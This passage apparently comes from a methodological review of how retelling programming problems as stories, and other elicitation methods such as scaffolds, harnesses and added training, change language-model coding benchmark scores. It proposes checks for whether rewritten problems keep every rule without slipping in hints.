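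| Story writer | Writer's own Codeforces score (%) | HumanEval (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) | Codeforces (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (repeated sampling) | – | 81.31 | 26.36 | 18.01 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 60.00 | 89.76 | 32.22 | 27.41 |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 47.17 | 87.86 | 28.86 | 22.61 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 38.87 | 83.45 | 28.64 | 21.71 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 30.18 | 89.22 | 29.35 | 23.50 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 23.77 | 87.75 | 28.86 | 22.76 |
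| Qwen 2.5 32B | not reported | 90.67 | 26.05 | 22.30 |

Gemini was the best of the group at programming, and its stories helped most on the two harder sets. On Codeforces they raised scores by 9.4 percentage points, while the others' stories raised them by between 3.7 and 5.5. This could be because the rewriter supplies part of the method, or more simply because Gemini wrote clearer and more accurate stories.

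Among the other five writers, those better at programming did not generally write more helpful stories. GPT-4.1-mini solved 50.3% of the LiveCodeBench problems itself and Gemma 2 27B only 27.4%, but Gemma's stories helped slightly more on that benchmark and a full point more on Codeforces.

The three open writers often failed to produce a valid story, and Jang and colleagues scored only problems with at least eight usable samples. Every LiveCodeBench score with Qwen's stories corresponds to a whole number of problems out of 119, so 56 of the 175 problems seem to be missing, while the baseline covers all of them. If the writers failed more often on long or complicated problems, the remaining problems were easier and the scores with their stories are too high.

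Gemma's figures are the most reliable of the three, because they cover all of LiveCodeBench and at least 95% of the samples on the other sets. Even if every solver had failed every missing problem, Gemma's averages would be about 83.6% on HumanEval and 22.5% on Codeforces, both above the baseline. The same assumption would put Qwen's Codeforces average at 14.6%, well below the baseline.

Gemma's stories also helped models that were better at programming than Gemma. Mistral-Small, which beat Gemma on Codeforces by about 7 points under repeated sampling, rose from 29.2% to 33.5% with Gemma's stories. On LiveCodeBench, Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B solved 71 problems with them, up from 54, although Gemma had solved only 48. Gemma's stories may sometimes have contained a useful idea that a stronger model missed, but probably not often enough to explain gains like these, so variety is a more likely explanation.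 The standard prompt may also have suited Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B poorly, since the model scored lower on Codeforces than the 7B version and improved with every other prompting method tried.

Other studies also found that one model can help another. Hadhoud and colleagues had five strong models write plans and three open models write programs from them. Each programming model did at least as well with another model's plan as with its own, and sometimes better than with an expert's. The researchers allowed only one attempt per problem, so variety between attempts cannot explain the result.

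On science questions, stories from a better writer raised Phi-3 Mini's score only slightly above what it achieved with its own. Sadiri Javadi and colleagues gave it stories written by Llama 3 70B, and it scored 25.3%, compared with 22.7% with its own stories. Llama scored 51.0% with the same kind of story, so the stories transferred little of its advantage to Phi-3 Mini. With no story, Phi-3 Mini scored 28.8%, higher than with either set of stories.

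### Stories without algorithm labels

Jang and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the story form by removing the algorithm and genre sections from the rewriting prompt. The resulting stories did nearly as well as the standard ones, and sometimes better:

| Solver | Problems | Repeated sampling (%) | Stories without labels (%) | Standard stories (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open models | HumanEval | 81.31 | 91.90 | 89.76 |
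| Open models | LiveCodeBench | 26.36 | 30.71 | 32.22 |
| Open models | Codeforces | 18.01 | 26.93 | 27.41 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | HumanEval | 96.19 | 97.14 | 96.19 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | LiveCodeBench | 49.71 | 58.29 | 57.14 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | Codeforces | 60.00 | 64.09 | 67.55 |

For the open models, stories written without category labels kept 95% of the gain on Codeforces and 74% on LiveCodeBench. This shows that the rewriter need not choose from a list of eight categories before it writes. The paper concludes that most of the benefit comes from reorganising the problem, and that the labels give extra guidance on difficult problems.

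It does not show that the stories contain no hints. Jang and colleagues' software strips the label lines from the standard stories anyway, so any hint has to be in the body of the story. According to the paper, the other guidelines stayed the same. If these included the request to introduce and explain the algorithm, the rewriter was still told to discuss the method. Even without that request, a model that recognises a standard problem may describe the goal in terms of the solution, as the simplified version of *Mocha and Math* does.

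Reading the stories would answer this question better than editing the prompt. A researcher could count the stories that name an algorithm or state a step that the original problem leaves the solver to discover, then compare the gains on problems with and without such stories.

### Shuffled parts, odd genres and missing examples

Three other experiments, all with Gemini-2.5-Flash, test which features of a story matter. In one, Jang and colleagues combined the task overview from one story with the constraints from a second and the examples from a third, all written for the same problem. A shuffled version of the robot problem might describe scavenger bots in the overview, a dragon's cave in the constraints, and a space station in the examples.

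The shuffled stories beat the original wording at every number of attempts, but complete stories did better. Some of the gain therefore does not require a single coherent plot. The advantage over the original wording held even with one attempt, where variety cannot help, so it is one of the few signs that a typical story makes a correct program more likely.

Shuffling leaves any hint in the task overview intact, so the experiment cannot show whether a story helps through its presentation or by supplying the method. Jang and colleagues attribute the lower scores compared with complete stories to the loss of coherence, but the parts may also have used different names for the same thing, which would make the task harder to follow.

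In another experiment, the rewriter had to use one of 20 unsuitable genres, including a tax return, a divorce decree, a radio weather forecast and a gravestone inscription. It still chose an algorithm for each problem, but scores were lower than with the standard stories on both sets tested. An algorithm label by itself therefore does not give the full benefit.

Jang and colleagues take the drop as evidence that models do best with genres that suit the problem. But the unsuitable genres also make it hard to state the whole task. A rewriter that has to fit input limits, several rules and two worked examples into a gravestone inscription is likely to leave something out. Comparing two genres with room for the full task, such as a fantasy quest and a detective story, would test the effect of genre with less risk of losing information.

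The last of the three experiments removed the example inputs and outputs from both kinds of prompt:

| Problems | Original with examples (%) | Original without (%) | Story with examples (%) | Story without (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.19 | 93.33 | 96.19 | 96.19 |
| LiveCodeBench | 53.14 | 38.29 | 57.14 | 52.00 |
| Codeforces | 60.00 | 35.10 | 67.55 | 57.36 |

Removing the examples lowered scores by an average of 14.2 points with the original wording and 5.1 points with the stories. On Codeforces, the advantage of stories grew from 7.6 points to 22.3. The benefit therefore cannot come only from retelling the examples as story events.

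But the hint explanation also predicts a wider gap. Examples help a solver check its reading of the rules, and a solver that already has an explanation of the method needs them less. Jang and colleagues do not say whether the rewriter could see the examples while it wrote. If it could, it may have used them to clear up an ambiguous rule, and the solver would have kept that benefit after the examples were removed. A fair comparison would also withhold the examples from the rewriter.

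### Wrong algorithms and faulty implementations

Jang and colleagues also looked at why programs failed. They used Gemini to label the algorithm in each program. For each problem, they treated the most common algorithm among the correct programs, from both wordings combined, as the right one. Incorrect programs that used it counted as implementation errors, and the rest counted as using the wrong algorithm. The researchers excluded problems on which all the programs were correct or all were incorrect.

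Stories reduced both wrong algorithm choices and implementation errors on both sets analysed. The hint explanation easily accounts for the first reduction, but the second is harder to attribute to a label for the method. In the robot problem, for example, the faulty program already used dynamic programming but mishandled the effect of neutralising a robber. A clearer account of the rules might prevent such a mistake, but so might a detailed explanation of the method.

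The method for choosing the right algorithm favours the stories. Many contest problems have several valid solutions, but only the algorithm most common among the correct programs counts as right. Stories produced more of the correct programs, so they had more influence on that choice, and those programs may have followed the algorithm the rewriter chose. A program written from the original wording could use another valid algorithm, contain one small bug, and be counted as having the wrong algorithm.

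Labels also describe a method only crudely. Hadhoud and colleagues had an expert competitive programmer examine 22 plans written by two models. The expert's labels for the plans often differed from those for the official solutions even when the plan was correct, and one faulty plan had the right label. A plan's correctness mattered much more than its label to whether the program was accepted. Of the 15 correct plans, 12 led to accepted programs, while none of the 7 incorrect ones did.

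Jang and colleagues also measured how often the algorithm in a correct program matched the one the rewriter had chosen, which bears more directly on whether the rewriter passes on a method. On all three sets, the algorithms matched more often with stories than with the original wording, so the body of the story must have influenced the solver's approach. Jang and colleagues present this as a strength of rewriting tasks as stories, and it may be one, but it is also the paper's clearest evidence that stories carry information about how to solve the problem.

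The code also differed in structure. Correct Codeforces programs contained an average of 2.34 functions with stories and 1.82 without, and on LiveCodeBench the figures were 0.98 and 0.90. Code written with stories was nested 2 to 3% more deeply. The paper presents this as a sign of more modular, step-by-step programming. However, the comparison covers all correct programs, including those for problems the model solved only with stories. If those problems needed longer programs, the average would rise without any change in how the model writes code. Comparing programs for the same problems would remove this difficulty, but it still would not show where the idea for the solution came from.

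### Generic Story of Thought prompts

If the details of StoryCoder's prompt matter, a more general storytelling method should do much worse. Jang and colleagues tried one such method, Story of Thought, on the same programming problems. In Story of Thought, a model collects background knowledge and then writes an explanation.

| Solver | Problems | Repeated sampling (%) | Story of Thought (%) | StoryCoder (%) |
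|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open models | HumanEval | 81.31 | 88.57 | 89.76 |
| Open models | LiveCodeBench | 26.36 | 29.86 | 32.22 |
| Open models | Codeforces | 18.01 | 26.03 | 27.41 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | HumanEval | 96.19 | 94.29 | 96.19 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | LiveCodeBench | 49.71 or 53.14 | 50.86 | 57.14 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | Codeforces | 60.00 | 61.86 | 67.55 |

Story of Thought consistently improved the open models' results, scoring higher than repeated sampling in 23 of 24 comparisons, although Jang and colleagues write that its improvements are not consistent. Averaged over the three sets, it gave these models about four fifths of StoryCoder's gain. On Codeforces, Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B scored 33.0% with Story of Thought and 27.1% with StoryCoder. StoryCoder's specialised story format therefore adds fairly little for the open models.

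Gemini gained almost nothing from Story of Thought. If Gemini wrote the open models' explanations as well as their stories, the difference between its results and theirs is easy to understand, because the explanations would give a weaker model knowledge that Gemini already has. Jang and colleagues do not say which model wrote the explanations. StoryCoder's stories did raise Gemini's score on Codeforces, by 7.6 points, without a stronger model's help.

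### When a model writes its own story

A model that writes its own story may still identify the right algorithm in the first call and use it as a hint in the second. Whether this counts as the model's own ability depends on what the score is meant to measure.

Both calls use the same model, and the second call's input comes entirely from the problem and the first call's output. If the two calls together produce a correct program, the model can solve the problem with that amount of computation. This is ordinary elicitation, similar to letting a model write out its reasoning before it answers. It doesn't show that the model could solve the problem in a single call, or that the story form was needed, since a plain plan might have worked as well.

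When a stronger model rewrites the task for the solver, the score measures the two models together. A company might reasonably use such a pair, but the score is poor evidence of what the solver could do alone. Two open models gained more from Gemini's stories than from their own. Gemma 2 27B's Codeforces score rose by 4.7 points with its own stories and 8.6 with Gemini's. Mistral-Small's rose by 5.5 and 13.6 points, although the 5.5 figure leaves out some of the samples. About half of Gemma's larger gain and three fifths of Mistral's therefore depended on having Gemini write the stories.

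The results are less favourable when a model writes its own plan in plain language. Hadhoud and colleagues asked each of their 19 models to write a plan and then a program that followed it. The average score was 23.1%, compared with 23.2% without a plan. Eight models improved, ten got worse and one stayed the same. DeepSeek-R1 gained 16.9 points, while GPT-OSS-120B lost 9.6. Gemini-2.5-Flash solved 31 problems with a plan and 32 without.

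These models had one attempt, and the prompt told them to follow the plan exactly, so a bad plan was hard to recover from. With more attempts, a model can try several plans. Wang, Cassano and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write five solution sketches for each of 75 problems that it solved only some of the time, then sampled 25 programs per sketch. The success rate for a given sketch tended towards 0% or 100%. Success therefore depended mostly on the sketch, so trying several sketches was more useful than repeating one.

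PlanSearch, a search method, builds on this finding. The model lists observations about a problem, combines them in different ways and writes a program from each combination. With 200 attempts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 77.0% of the LiveCodeBench problems this way, compared with 60.6% under repeated sampling. It wrote all the plans itself, without stories. If StoryCoder works in a similar way, its same-model gain is real but comes more from planning and variety than from the narrative.

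### A test of the two explanations

A direct test would vary the story form and the hint separately. One model would prepare four versions of each problem:

| | No hint | Method stated |
|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | Paraphrase screened for hints | The same paraphrase plus two sentences on the method |
| Story | Story screened for hints | The same story plus the same two sentences |

The screening would have to cover the whole text, because an algorithm can be recognisable without its name. Every version would have to keep all the original rules and examples. The researchers would give each solver every version. They would record the success rate for a single attempt, averaged over several versions of each kind, and the result for ten attempts.

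If the screened stories beat the screened paraphrases on single attempts, the story form helps the solver use ability it already has. If they score the same, and adding the two sentences raises the score, the gain comes from the method rather than the story. Both could contribute, and the table would show how much. A further condition could state a plausible but wrong method, and a large drop in scores would confirm that solvers rely on the information in the rewrite about the algorithm.

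The researchers would run the test once with each model using its own texts and once with texts from a stronger model. They would also need a baseline that uses the same amount of computation. To set it up, they would count the tokens used for rewriting and for the longer prompts, then use the same number for extra attempts at the original wording, at a temperature suited to repeated sampling. Otherwise, any gain from a model's own texts might come only from the additional computation.

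Jang and colleagues could also run an easier check on the programs they already have. Gemini failed about 86 of the 265 Codeforces problems even with its own stories. If the open models did better on those problems with Gemini's stories, it would be hard to argue that Gemini had supplied the whole method. If they did no better, the result would be less informative, because problems that Gemini fails are probably too hard for the open models however they are worded.

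## How to check that a rewrite asks the same question

An experiment can separate the effect of the story form from the effect of hints only if all its rewrites keep every rule of the original and some of them also add no hints. A rewrite is faithful if it has the same set of correct programs as the original and gives no extra help in finding one. A rewriter can miss this standard by dropping or changing a requirement, or by adding a hint.

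### One problem and three bad rewrites

Suppose the original problem supplies a list of up to 200,000 temperatures in order of time. The program must return the largest rise from one reading to a later one, or 0 if no later reading is higher. For 7, 3, 5, 9, 2 the answer is 6, because the temperature rises from 3 to 9. A rewriter could turn this into a story about a lighthouse keeper and make any of these errors:

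| Error | Content of the story | Result | Usual effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped requirement | Nothing about a temperature that never rises | For 9, 6, 2, a program may return −3, but the tests expect 0 | Lower |
| Changed requirement | The largest gap between any two readings, in either order | For 7, 3, 5, 9, 2, a program returns 7, but the tests expect 6 | Lower |
| Added hint | The keeper remembers the coldest reading so far and compares each new one with it | More programs are correct and fast enough | Higher |

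The hint reveals the main idea. Comparing every pair of readings in the longest list would take about 20 billion comparisons, while the keeper's method needs one pass.

If researchers keep the original hidden tests, they will catch some dropped or changed requirements, because a program that follows the story exactly can still fail those tests. The tests won't reveal hints such as the keeper's trick, because a hint doesn't change which programs are correct.

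The tests also miss some changes to the task. If the coldest reading comes before the warmest in every test list, the story about the largest gap has the same answers as the original task. A failed test also counts against the solver, even if the rewriter made the mistake.

The effects in the table are tendencies. Some models solved problems only after Akli and colleagues deleted a requirement from the prompt, so removing information can occasionally raise a score.

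Pass@10 counts a problem as solved if any of ten programs is correct, so added hints matter more than lost rules. In StoryCoder, a story that loses a rule affects at most two of a problem's ten programs, while a story with a useful hint can get the problem counted as solved by leading to just one correct program. Even if a rewriter lost rules as often as it added hints, the two kinds of error together could still raise pass@10.

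### What StoryCoder's filter checks

The filter that Jang and colleagues used checks only a story's length and whether the required parts are present. They nevertheless describe the pass rates as the proportion of stories that follow the rewriting guidelines properly. Those guidelines also require the rewriter to keep every rule and example, which the filter does not check because it does not compare the story with the original.

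One story by Gemma 2 9B begins with an archaeologist in an Amazon temple and later makes a king's value depend on an opponent's pieces. The filter rejected the story because the text then repeated itself up to the length limit. If the story had ended before the limit, it could have passed whether or not the original problem involved a king.

"Valid" therefore means well formed, and the closed models' perfect pass rate is no evidence that their stories were faithful.

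### A model's ratings of preserved meaning

In *Chain-of-Code Collapse*, Roh and colleagues checked whether the altered problems kept their meaning by giving Claude-3.7-Sonnet each one together with its original. The model was asked to say yes or no to whether the task, the input and output formats, the reasoning needed and the critical details were the same, and then to give an overall score. The paper describes the scale as 1 to 10, but the prompt uses 0 to 10. The average score was 8.89 for stories, 8.01 for game versions, 7.07 for problems moved to a new subject area, 6.71 for confusing examples and 3.82 for added constraints.

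An average score can hide rewrites that changed the task. In the rubric, 10 means that only cosmetic wording changed, and 1 to 3 means that the core task changed. A set of 84 stories that scored 10 and 16 that scored 3 would also average about 8.9. To judge the stories, readers would need to know how many scored below some threshold or, better, the score of each one. They would also need to know how well the ratings match human judgment. Roh and colleagues used a model as the rater partly to avoid the fatigue and subjectivity of human raters, and they report no comparison with human ratings.

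The low score for added constraints deserves more attention than the paper gives it. Roh and colleagues describe these constraints as logically inert, but one of their examples changes the requirement by stating that the input is a palindrome, which reads the same in both directions. A program may rely on that promise, handle only palindromes, and fail when the original tests supply other inputs.

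They also report 11 cases in which Gemini-2.5-Flash succeeded with an added constraint after failing the original, and suggest that the constraints spelled out unstated assumptions, which would make some of them hints. But Gemini failed only five of the 100 originals in the main results, so at least six of these cases must come from another run or from a counting error.

### Tests that no longer match the task

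Roh and colleagues also reversed the objective of each problem, for example from maximum to minimum. They told the rewriter to update the examples but graded many of the resulting programs against the original answers.

In the problem about counting passengers over 60, the answer for ages 75, 92 and 40 is 2. The reversed version asks how many are 60 or younger, so the answer is 1. Claude-3.7-Sonnet, DeepSeek-14B and Gemini-2.5-Flash all returned 1, and the grader marked them wrong. Qwen2.5-Coder returned 2, the answer to the original question, and passed.

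This kind of grading rewards models that ignore the prompt. The scores for each difficulty level add up to 25 of the 100 reversed problems solved for Qwen2.5-Coder and 22 for Gemini-2.5-Flash. On the original problems, Gemini solved 95 and Qwen solved 59.

In a milder version of the experiment, even the expected answers differed between models. One problem is to count the pairs in which the first digit of one number and the last digit of a later number have no common factor above 1. For the example input, the correct answer is 7, or 3 if the program must count the other pairs instead. The grader used 3 as the expected answer for Llama 3.1 8B but 0 for Claude, DeepSeek-14B and Gemini, and 0 is wrong whichever pairs are counted.

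Roh and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and write that the scores do not reflect real ability to handle reversed objectives. They still conclude that the results expose a blind spot in the models' reasoning, but scores based on the wrong answer key cannot establish that. Running one correct program for each reversed task against its tests would have revealed the fault before any model was tested.

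### A separate judge and three human readers

In their study of deliberately worse prompts, Akli and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to alter the problems and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B to judge whether each altered prompt followed the rule for that type of change and whether a real developer could plausibly have written it. Using a separate judge reduces the risk that a model overlooks its own mistakes, although this judge was also one of the ten models tested on the problems.

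The rewriter followed its instructions for at least 99% of the prompts with vaguer wording or damaged formatting. When it had to delete exactly one requirement, it complied for 89% of HumanEval prompts and 85% of LiveCodeBench prompts. For the rest, the judge found that it had not removed exactly one requirement or had also changed something else.

Three of the researchers then independently assessed a sample of 100 prompts and settled disagreements by majority vote. They agreed with the judge on 97% of the compliance ratings and 86% of the naturalness ratings.

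The judge's 97% agreement with the researchers is weak evidence that it catches faulty prompts, because it approved about 95% of prompts on average across the six combinations of benchmark and change. If the researchers approved a similar share, a judge that approved everything would have agreed with them about 95% of the time. The sample would then contain only about five faulty prompts, too few to estimate reliably how many faults the judge misses.

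Akli and colleagues also measured how thoroughly the LiveCodeBench tests exercised the programs that became correct after a change. On average, the tests ran 91.2% of the lines and took 83.4% of the possible branches, such as the two outcomes of an if-statement. This makes it less likely that the programs passed because the tests skipped most of the code. However, coverage counts only code that exists, so a program with no code for a temperature that never rises can reach 100% even if no test includes that case.

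### A rewording control

Rewriting with a language model might lower scores even when the task stays the same, for example because the new text is clumsier. *Memorize or Generalize?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect. Its main experiment used a language model to change each task slightly, to see whether the models being tested would fall back on a familiar solution. As a control, the same language model reworded each original problem without changing its task, reference solution, function signature or tests.

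The reported drops in accuracy are relative, with any rise counted as zero. On MBPP+, a set of 378 short Python problems, the average drop was 0% when the problems were reworded and 11.8% when the task itself changed. On BigCodeBench, whose 1,140 problems require the use of software libraries, the average drop was 5.4% with rewording and 45.9% with a changed task. New wording alone therefore explains little of the drop in accuracy.

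Although the figure for MBPP+ is zero, all six models scored slightly higher on the reworded problems. On BigCodeBench, four of the five models compared lost 1.4 to 3.3 percentage points. Some rewordings may have lost a detail, or the models may have been sensitive to the phrasing. The control cannot distinguish between these explanations.

An experiment with stories also needs plain paraphrases by the same rewriter as a control. If the paraphrases lower the score, the rewriter may be losing information, and its stories should be checked for the same problem. Gemini-2.5-Flash's score on Codeforces fell with paraphrases, which is a reason to check its stories.

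Chen and colleagues also avoided the mismatch between tasks and tests. For each changed MBPP+ problem, they kept the original test inputs and computed new expected outputs by running the new reference solution. Four programmers who did not see the models' results then reviewed every changed problem. On the first pass, they accepted 97.6% of the MBPP+ problems and 94.9% of the BigCodeBench problems, and the rest went back to the rewriter.

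MIMIC, described in *The Imitation Game*, computes the answer to each story question by running code that Codeforces had accepted for the original problem. It examines the branches and loops in that code to choose input values that exercise different parts of it. The answers are right for the original rules, but if the story has lost or altered a rule, the answer no longer fits the question, and a solver that reads the story carefully gets no credit.

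### Stricter checks from other benchmarks

Requiring every rewrite to meet a minimum score is stricter than requiring a high average. Sayeedi and colleagues first ran automatic checks on each of their hardened problems, then had a model score it from 0 to 5 on four criteria. A rewrite needed at least 4 both for having only one reasonable interpretation and for containing all the necessary information. It needed a 5 for faithfulness, which meant requiring the same thing as the original for every possible input.

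Checking each part of a specification separately is more demanding than asking for one verdict. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), which concerns programs that come with a proof of correctness, used a model to compare each translated specification with its source on preconditions (what the input must satisfy), postconditions (what the output must satisfy) and invariants (what must stay true while the program runs). In a contest problem, the counterparts are the input limits, the required answer and the rules of the process.

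*RePro* (2026) adds formal proof to the checks on rewritten mathematics problems. A model translates each rewrite into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Another check compares the prose with the Lean version three times, and the system keeps the rewrite only if all three verdicts are "consistent". The system must then find a proof that Lean accepts and an answer that matches the question. This establishes that the answer is correct, but the paper says it does not formally guarantee that the prose and the Lean version have the same meaning. Requiring three verdicts is also less strict than it sounds, because the checker runs at temperature zero and will tend to repeat its mistakes.

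In back-translation, a checker who has seen only the rewrite turns it back into a plain statement, and someone compares that statement with the original. *VeriEquivBench* (2025) includes a similar prompt for formal specifications. It tells the model to think of the smallest program that would satisfy the specification and then describe the problem that program solves. If a specification requires only that the result lie within a range, the program can return any value in the range, and the description will show how little the specification requires. Asking for the smallest program would also expose the lighthouse story that omits the case of no rise, because a program that returns −3 for 9, 6, 2 satisfies that story.

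Jang and colleagues compare their labelling of algorithms in finished programs to back-translation. But their labelling recovers the solver's method, and checking whether a rewrite asks the same question requires recovering the task.

Another check is to solve the problem from the rewrite alone. If the resulting program passes the original tests, the rewrite probably contained enough information. The closest thing in StoryCoder is its set of prompts that omit the original problem statement. All eight open models wrote a program from each of Gemini's stories in this form, so Jang and colleagues could list the stories that no model solved, even though some had solved the original problem. Those stories would be the best ones to inspect for rules that were lost in rewriting.

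Back-translation and solving from the rewrite alone can both miss a rule that the rewrite left out, because a model that recognises a famous problem can fill in the rule from memory. Both checks therefore work best on recent problems.

### A combined protocol

None of these methods covers all three errors, but they work well together in a fixed order. Before any solver attempts a story, researchers should complete every check that can reject it, so that the results cannot influence which stories they keep. If they drop a problem, they should also drop it from the baseline.

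The checker first lists each requirement from the original problem alone as a separate item, including the input limits, required output, rules, special cases, format and examples. For the temperature problem, "a later reading" and "0 if no later reading is higher" would be separate items. A model can draft the list, but a person should correct it. At ten minutes per problem, the 545 problems in StoryCoder's main comparison would take about 90 hours. The list will miss requirements that the hidden tests enforce but the original problem doesn't state.

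A model that is neither the rewriter nor a solver then marks every item as kept, missing or changed, and quotes the sentence in the story that expresses it. It should also list every statement in the story that matches no item. For the story about Pathfinder Unit 7, this comparison would find two differences. LeetCode's statement explicitly covers cells with a value of zero, while the story mentions only positive and negative values, which is harmless because a zero changes nothing. The other difference is the mention of dynamic programming.

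The comparison is affordable. Chen and colleagues put the cost of a round of rewriting at about 450 US dollars. That is about ten cents per text if the figure covers all three of their types of rewrite, or thirty cents if it covers only one. At a similar price per comparison, StoryCoder's 2,725 stories from one rewriter would cost between 270 and 810 dollars.

The comparison will miss some errors, depending on the judge, and researchers can measure this by planting errors. *claimcheck* (2026) plants them in formal statements by negating a statement or weakening "for all" to "there exists", so the right verdict is known in advance. For stories, researchers could take 150 good ones, delete a rule from 50, alter a rule in another 50 and add a hint to the rest. The share of planted errors the judge finds would be far more informative than its overall agreement with people. Planted errors may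 be easier to spot than natural ones, so the measured share is probably too high.

Next, the researchers run a reference solution on the examples as they appear in the story and check that it returns the stated answers. The run takes seconds once they have a correct program, though they may have to write one if no solution has been published. This check catches altered numbers and answers in the examples, but it misses changes in the prose if the rewriter copied the examples correctly, so at least one strong model should also try to solve the problem from the story alone.

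Checking a story for hints requires readers who do not know how the models scored. Some programmers read only the story and others only the original, and each writes down the method the text suggests and the words that suggested it. If eight of ten readers of the story and seven of ten readers of the original name dynamic programming, the story revealed little that the original did not. If only two readers of the original name it, the story supplied the method. With three readers per version and ten minutes per text, 50 problems would take 50 hours of skilled work. The readers will miss wording that helps a model but means nothing to a person, such as a new variable name that no longer leads the model to an unsuitable solution.

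People should also audit a random sample of the stories that passed. For *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026), which rewrites tasks based on real software faults, reviewers inspected 100 random cases at each level of rewriting. They confirmed that both versions described the same task and gave equivalent information for solving it, a standard that also covers hints.

A sample of 100 stories would contain no faults about one time in twenty even if 3% of all stories were faulty. In StoryCoder, 3% would be about 82 stories, and if each belonged to a different problem, they would affect 15% of the problems. The average gain from stories was only about 6.5 percentage points. So after the solvers have run, it is also worth reading every story with a fail-to-pass result, mixed with an equal number of others so that the readers can't tell which ones succeeded.

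The last step is to publish every rewrite, including the rejected ones, with its original and the programs written from it. Roh and colleagues released their altered problems, so other people can look for faults that the automatic scores missed. Publishing takes little effort, but future models may train on the published texts, so later experiments will need new problems.

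## How far elicitation moves scores

Rewording a problem is one of the easiest forms of elicitation. Researchers have also measured how much additional training, better software and more computation raise scores, and the gains from rewriting tasks as stories can be compared with those results.

### Training and tools for GPT-4

In 2024, METR measured how much two kinds of work had improved GPT-4 as an agent, a model that uses software tools over many steps. It used 195 fairly easy tasks, including programming puzzles, server repairs, science questions and rough numerical estimates. Each attempt could use up to 500,000 tokens, by which point success rates had levelled off.

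GPT-4 completed 5% of the tasks before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions, using a simple scaffold that let it run commands and Python code. The version released in June 2023, after that training, completed 30% in the same scaffold. METR puts the gain at 26 percentage points, based on unrounded scores. That is about as large as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold.

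METR then made its own attempt to raise the score, adjusting the prompts and adding tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. In the most elaborate version, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose among them. These changes raised the score from 30% to 38%, which was not a statistically significant gain. Each score had a margin of error of about 6 points, so if the two are treated as independent, the true gain could be from roughly zero to 16 points.

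The measurement may exaggerate what OpenAI's training added, because METR spent only a day or two on the raw model's prompt. It may also understate what outsiders could add, because METR lacked full access to the model and did not, for example, fine-tune the agent on human demonstrations. Two open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simple one with the same model, so changing the scaffold, like changing the wording, can lower a score as well as raise it.

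METR tentatively concluded that outsiders would find it hard to improve a well-trained model dramatically. Scaffolds for later models have produced much larger gains.

### Scaffolds for software repair

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a set of human-checked software problems. Their scaffold gave the model a command line, Python and a file editor, and limited it to 50 messages and 2 million tokens per task. The model solved about 33% of the tasks with this scaffold, compared with 62.2% for the best public scaffold known to use Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

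According to Pimpale and colleagues, the best scaffolds usually give a model more tools or more computation. Many also build in knowledge of the benchmark, such as separate prompts for finding the fault, writing tests and retrying. This helps someone who wants software repaired, but it means that part of the method for solving the task comes from the scaffold's developers rather than the model, as part of it may come from the rewriter in StoryCoder.

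The higher score is also the best of many competing entries, while the lower one comes from a single simple scaffold, which favours the higher figure. Anthropic released two models named Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, and if the two scaffolds used different ones, some of the gap comes from the difference between the models.

The size of a gap also depends on how hard people have tried to raise the score. For January 2026, Pimpale and colleagues forecast 54% on SWE-bench Verified with a simple scaffold and 87% with the best one. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, they forecast 55% and 66%. They attribute the smaller difference to the much smaller effort developers had put into Cybench, so a small gap may mean only that few people have worked on the benchmark.

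### One model at 70% and 100%

A more recent case involves no knowledge of the tasks. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard setup and 100% in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to the benchmark organisers' figures quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

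The organisers published more detail on an earlier version of the model in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted setup preserves the model's own reasoning from one request to the next. It also uses compaction, which shortens the record of a long conversation so that the model can continue. The scores and total costs depended on how much reasoning the testers allowed:

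| Reasoning effort | Standard setup (%) | Cost | Adapted setup (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6 | $48,090 | 98.4 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8 | $40,705 | 99.9 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | $37,317 | 98.4 | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | $26,098 | 98.6 | $17,332 |

The usual comparison, 62.7% against 99.9%, uses each setup's best score. At equal effort, the gap ranges from 36 points at the maximum setting to 60 points at medium. More effort raised the standard setup's score by 24 points but barely changed the adapted one's. The adapted setup also cost less at every level, so greater spending cannot explain its higher scores. ARC Prize reports that higher effort generally cost less because the model finished the games in fewer actions.

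OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the effect of retained reasoning and compaction, the same two settings that distinguish the adapted setup. With them, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game, while no frontier model on the public leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI had an interest in reporting a higher score, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra also showed a large gain.

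The title of Constantin's (2026) news report, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, draws too sharp a contrast between the harness (another word for scaffold) and the model. Astra scored 62.7% without the adapter. The adapter lets the model reuse its own earlier work, and nothing in ARC Prize's description suggests that it contains information about the games. This makes it a cleaner case of elicitation than a scaffold with instructions for finding and fixing bugs.

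Constantin also reports that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch, so a quoted result needs a date as well as a setup. The choice of setup also affects comparisons between models. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the standard score rose by 7.6 points, but the adapted score rose by only 0.1 because it was already near its maximum.

### Larger computing budgets

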